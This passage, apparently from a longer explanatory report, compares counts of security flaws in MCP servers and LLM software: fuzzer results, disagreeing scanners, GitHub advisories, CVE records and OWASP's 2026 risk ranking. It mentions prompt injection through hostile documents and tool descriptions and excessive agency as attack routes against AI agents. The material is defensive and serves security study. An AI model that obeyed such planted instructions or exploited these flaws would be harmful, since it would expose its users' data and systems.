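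ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 as harmless or intended behaviour, and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 bugs in 343 tools (one bug can affect several tools) on 118 of the 273 servers sampled, or 43%. The faulty tools are about a tenth of the 3,405 that the servers list, but only about 1,500 tools executed in a full run, so the share of faulty tools is probably closer to a fifth.

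| Kind of bug | Number | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns part of its input without making it safe to display |
| Path traversal | 64 | Opens files outside the permitted area |
| Log injection | 58 | Writes line breaks from its input into a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts internal machines |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends it out in the same call |
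| Command injection | 3 | Runs part of its input as a command |
| Leftover file | 1 | Leaves a temporary file behind |

Reflected output matters when a browser displays the result. Suppose the imaginary shop's search tool replies "No products found for" and repeats the search term. If the term contains web page code and the assistant's website inserts the reply into the page unchanged, the customer's browser may run that code. This attack, called cross-site scripting, can let an attacker act as the customer on that website. But many assistants display results as plain text, and the model had already read the term when it wrote the call, so most of these 115 bugs are probably minor unless the host also makes a mistake.

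Log injection lets an attacker forge entries in a server's records. Suppose the shop's search tool writes each search term to its log, and somebody searches for "teapot" followed by a line break and an invented refund:

```
10:14 search: teapot
10:15 refund approved for order 1182
```

Only the first line is genuine. The forgery doesn't refund anything, but it could mislead an employee investigating a complaint or another program that reads the log. The researchers rate the impact as low when the log is only temporary debugging output. A server can avoid the problem by storing its logs as structured records, with the search term in its own field.

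These two kinds account for 173 of the 253 bugs. Another 64 are path traversal, which is usually more serious because an attacker may be able to read or overwrite private files. Path traversal is therefore the most worrying result in the study, although it ranks second in the table.

The ranking also depends on which checks the researchers thought to include. They added the checks for reflected output and data exfiltration late in development, after a test run exposed bugs that no existing check covered. Without them, ToFu would have reported neither kind of flaw, and path traversal would have ranked first.

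### What ToFu can't detect

ToFu tests one call at a time, so it can't find flaws that appear only after a series of calls, such as the shop's discount flaw. It also misses races between programs that use the same file, and unsafe settings that have no visible effect during a call.

Servers that need a login are a larger gap. ToFu ran all 123 tools of a server for Sitecore, a system for managing websites, but the login blocked all except one. A server for Google's office programs also had only one working tool, because the researchers hadn't connected a Google account. Many other servers never entered the sample for similar reasons. These servers often hold private data, so the study excludes many of those where a missing ownership check would do the most harm. In any case, none of the 74 checks covers whether a caller owns a record.

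Resource exhaustion is missing from the table partly because of how the researchers defined a security bug. In one full run, their check for slow calls flagged 79 tools, but they treated this as a sign of poor robustness instead. One server started processes without limit on their test machine. Another deleted files outside its workspace, which is a good reason to run such tests in a sandbox.

ToFu also missed some bugs because of the time limit. It found 22 of the 253 bugs only in much longer runs on 34 servers, so longer runs on the other servers would probably have found more.

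### Scanners that disagree

Many companies use automatic scanners to decide whether a plugin is safe to install. Ananto and colleagues ran five other programs on the same 273 servers:

| Program | Method | Servers with a warning | Also reported by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Runs tools with harmful inputs | 118 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reviews each tool's code | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | Searches source code for known patterns | 95 | 56 |
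| ToolFuzz | Has an agent use the tools and reports failures | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP | Follows arguments through the code to risky operations | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Examines descriptions and compares them with the code | 46 | 23 |

At least one program issued a warning for 206 of the 273 servers. Only ToFu's results were checked by hand, so the other numbers may include many false alarms. ToFu's developers also ran the comparison. The totals for ToFu and Claude differ by one server, but only 71 servers appear in both.

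The programs' results differ partly because they define a flaw differently. Cisco's scanner gave the Sitecore server 44 warnings, mostly because the words in its descriptions suggested powerful functions, such as running scripts. VIPER-MCP, which has a second stage where an agent attempts a real attack, confirmed attacks on 11 servers. ToFu reported nothing on four of those, because their tools are meant to run code that the caller supplies. Both results are defensible, because a tool that runs any code is dangerous to connect to an assistant that reads text from strangers, but its developer has nothing to repair, as with a database tool that accepts any SQL.

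Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, studied scanners on a much larger scale, collecting 64,611 different MCP servers. They used AI agents to install and repair the servers, and more than 37,000 could then be tested while running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the warnings in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct. Different scanners also often gave inconsistent results.

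Half or more of the servers may still have a flaw, because a server with ten warnings can be vulnerable even if nine of them are false. But a scanner that flags nearly every server as risky doesn't help a company choose between them.

Scanners can also miss obvious attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120, all with hostile instructions in a tool's description. The scanner may have improved since then, but a clean report from a program that mostly reads descriptions is weak evidence that the code is safe.

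### What published advisories record

Another way to count flaws is to collect the ones that developers and researchers have already reported. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, gathered 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They searched for words such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp", so the collection covers language model software in general, including programs that run models. These were the ten most frequent weaknesses:

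| Weakness | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 |
| Slow regular expressions (CWE-1333) | 14 |
| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | 12 |
| Uncontrolled consumption (CWE-400) | 11 |
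| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 |

Deserialization means turning stored data back into objects that a program can use, and some formats let the data run code in the process. A regular expression is a search pattern for text, and a badly written one can take extremely long on certain inputs. This flaw is a form of resource exhaustion, as are the two entries after it. Adding up the ten rows doesn't give the number of advisories, because one advisory may list several weaknesses.

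The researchers found no new class of code-level weakness. This is persuasive for the flaws in the table, which all predate language models. But GitHub's advisories classify flaws by CWE number, so counting those numbers isn't a very good way to discover a new class.

They therefore examined a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, leaving out packages that had little to do with language models. Two people independently labelled each advisory with the risks in OWASP's 2025 list, and they agreed closely. Of the 100 advisories, 18 involved prompt injection and 20 involved excessive agency, meaning a system has more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. Ten had both labels. In a typical example, an attacker's text influences a tool's arguments, and the software passes them to a command.

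An advisory's structured fields record the package, the affected versions, the severity and the CWE number, but not whether a hostile web page could trigger the flaw through a model. A company can search the database for command injection, but it has to read the descriptions to find the cases that a web page could trigger this way.

The most common label was supply chain risk, with 44 advisories. The label is broad, which makes the count less informative. The researchers applied the label to flaws in dependencies, plugins and the components around them, and nearly every open-source package is a component of something else.

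Counts limited to MCP are smaller and more sensitive to individual decisions. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 119 records up to February 2026 in the CVE database, but many concerned chips, industrial equipment and other products that share the abbreviation. Removing these and some incomplete records left 24, of which seven were command injection, five path traversal and four other ways to run code.

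*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a similar search that returned 116 records. The researchers kept 35, counting only open-source servers, while the other team also counted clients and development kits. They then searched the advisories and bug reports of 100 popular projects, which brought the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers, so about a third of the flaws seem to have come from outside their CVE search.

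A single product can change the result in the smaller collection, where Anthropic's Git server accounts for three of the 24 flaws. He and colleagues report that 87.5% of the flaws they collected were critical or high in severity, and they count all three Git flaws as critical. Other databases score one of the three, an argument injection flaw, below 9.0, the usual threshold for critical. Researchers and journalists also have more reason to pursue a serious flaw than a trivial one, so a high share of serious flaws in a public database doesn't show that most flaws in MCP software are serious.

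### How OWASP ranks the risks

In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for this one the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, 6,639 of these records had enough detail for automatic classifiers to assign a category. Cyber Security News reports that the practitioners' vote counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

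With those weights, the vote nearly always outweighs the incidents. If each were scored out of 10, a risk with 10 points from the vote and none from the incidents would score 7.5 overall, while one with 6 from the vote and 10 from the incidents would score 7.

The table lists the ranking in SC Media's order and compares it with the previous edition and with the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled. An advisory can appear in several rows.

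| Risk | 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Hidden context exposure | 8 | 7, as system prompt leakage | 0 |
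| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 | 12 |

The vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection. It ranked first overall but would not have made the list on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation was among the most frequent incidents but ranked seventh. The vote and the incident data matched closely on sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), considers excessive agency the clearest match.

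OWASP's document attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies' efforts to prevent it: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may be true, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any risk with few incidents. Another possible explanation, based on the advisories, is that when a hostile document leads a model to exploit a command injection flaw, the database may record only the command injection. Two people found the 18 cases of prompt injection by reading the text of each advisory.

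Improper output handling fell to last place in OWASP's list, which is at odds with the other counts. It means using a model's output without validating it, as a tool does when it accepts any path or command from a model. Most of ToFu's 253 bugs would fit this description. A developer who works through the list from the top might therefore deal last with the kind of mistake that researchers find most often in plugin code. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's view that the disagreements between vote and data "taught us more than the agreements did", so it seems better to use the list as a set of topics than as an order of work.

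### Why each count has a different winner

| Source | What it counts | Most frequent or highest | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ananto and colleagues | Confirmed bugs in servers that run without an account | Reflected output | Missing logins, ownership checks, sequences of calls |
| Shifat and colleagues | Advisories for open-source language model software | Code injection | Flaws in private services and flaws nobody reported |
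| He and colleagues | CVE records for MCP software | Command injection | The same |
| OWASP | Mainly practitioners' judgement | Prompt injection | Ordinary coding mistakes |

Injection, defined broadly to include file paths and web addresses, is the most common flaw in every count based on code. It accounts for 247 of ToFu's 253 bugs. Injection does seem very common, but it is also the easiest kind of flaw to find automatically. A program can send a bad file path to thousands of tools and check which file opens, without knowing anything about the business behind them.

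Broken access control needs a different test. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that most of the 7,973 MCP servers scanned on the public internet had no OAuth login. Some of these may be open on purpose or use another kind of login, but a survey based only on this check would find missing authentication to be by far the most common flaw. Akamai examined logins in its review of official servers and also found some missing.

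Targeted studies of other flaws also found many cases. AgentDoS looked for resource exhaustion, and the study of website chatbots looked for forged histories. Such results can't be combined into one ranking, because each study used its own set of products and its own definition of a flaw.

Reporting practices also distort the counts. A company that runs its own server can fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, since customers have nothing to update. The owner may also reject the report, as Alibaba did, which can delay a record by months or prevent it. A flaw in one customer's settings, such as the one that let Tenable's travel agent book a free trip, usually doesn't qualify for a CVE number because it isn't a flaw in a product.

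Logic flaws are probably the most undercounted. ToFu could detect that a screenshot tool shouldn't open files because the tool's description mentioned web pages. But a description such as "update a reservation" doesn't show that customers mustn't change the price, and a call that sets the price to zero looks like any other successful update. To recognise the error, a tester must know the company's rules and often make several calls in the right order.

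The shop's developers know its rules, so they can write these tests themselves. One test would repeat the steps of the discount flaw and fail if the discount remains. Another would change a reservation in every way a customer can and compare the final price with the price list. Public counts would not include flaws found by these tests, which is one reason the low number of reported logic flaws is weak evidence that they are rare.
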